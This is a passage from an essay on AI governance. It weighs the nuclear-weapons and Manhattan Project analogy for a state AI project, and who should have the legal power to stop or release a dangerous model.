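A nuclear launch order takes minutes, and nobody can recall the missiles. A model's release follows weeks of testing, many employees know about it in advance, and the company can withdraw the model later unless it has published the weights. A board can also dismiss its chief executive, although OpenAI's attempt suggests that this is difficult in practice. But voters elect the president, who has legal authority to launch nuclear weapons, while no comparable law determines who may release a dangerous model. Congress could require a second signature from somebody outside the company, which would address Gibbons's concern without a state project.

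A supporter of a state project could reply that it offers the best chance of getting the time Gibbons wants. Competing companies cannot easily slow down together, whereas a single project under a board with the power to refuse could stop for months. The comparison with atomic energy can also draw attention to what governments can control. AI and nuclear weapons both require finite physical inputs, according to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that otherwise finds them more different than alike. On the supporter's view, people should have copied the government's undivided control over what the Manhattan Project built, rather than the project's hurry.

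This is a good reply to the claim that the analogy must mislead, but politicians have not used the analogy this way. The US–China commission asked for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, and Wright called the race itself "Manhattan Project 2". Neither phrase suggests a project that would stop to check whether its product was safe. Anyone who wants a state project for the sake of caution would do better to give it another name and write the power to stop into the law that creates it.
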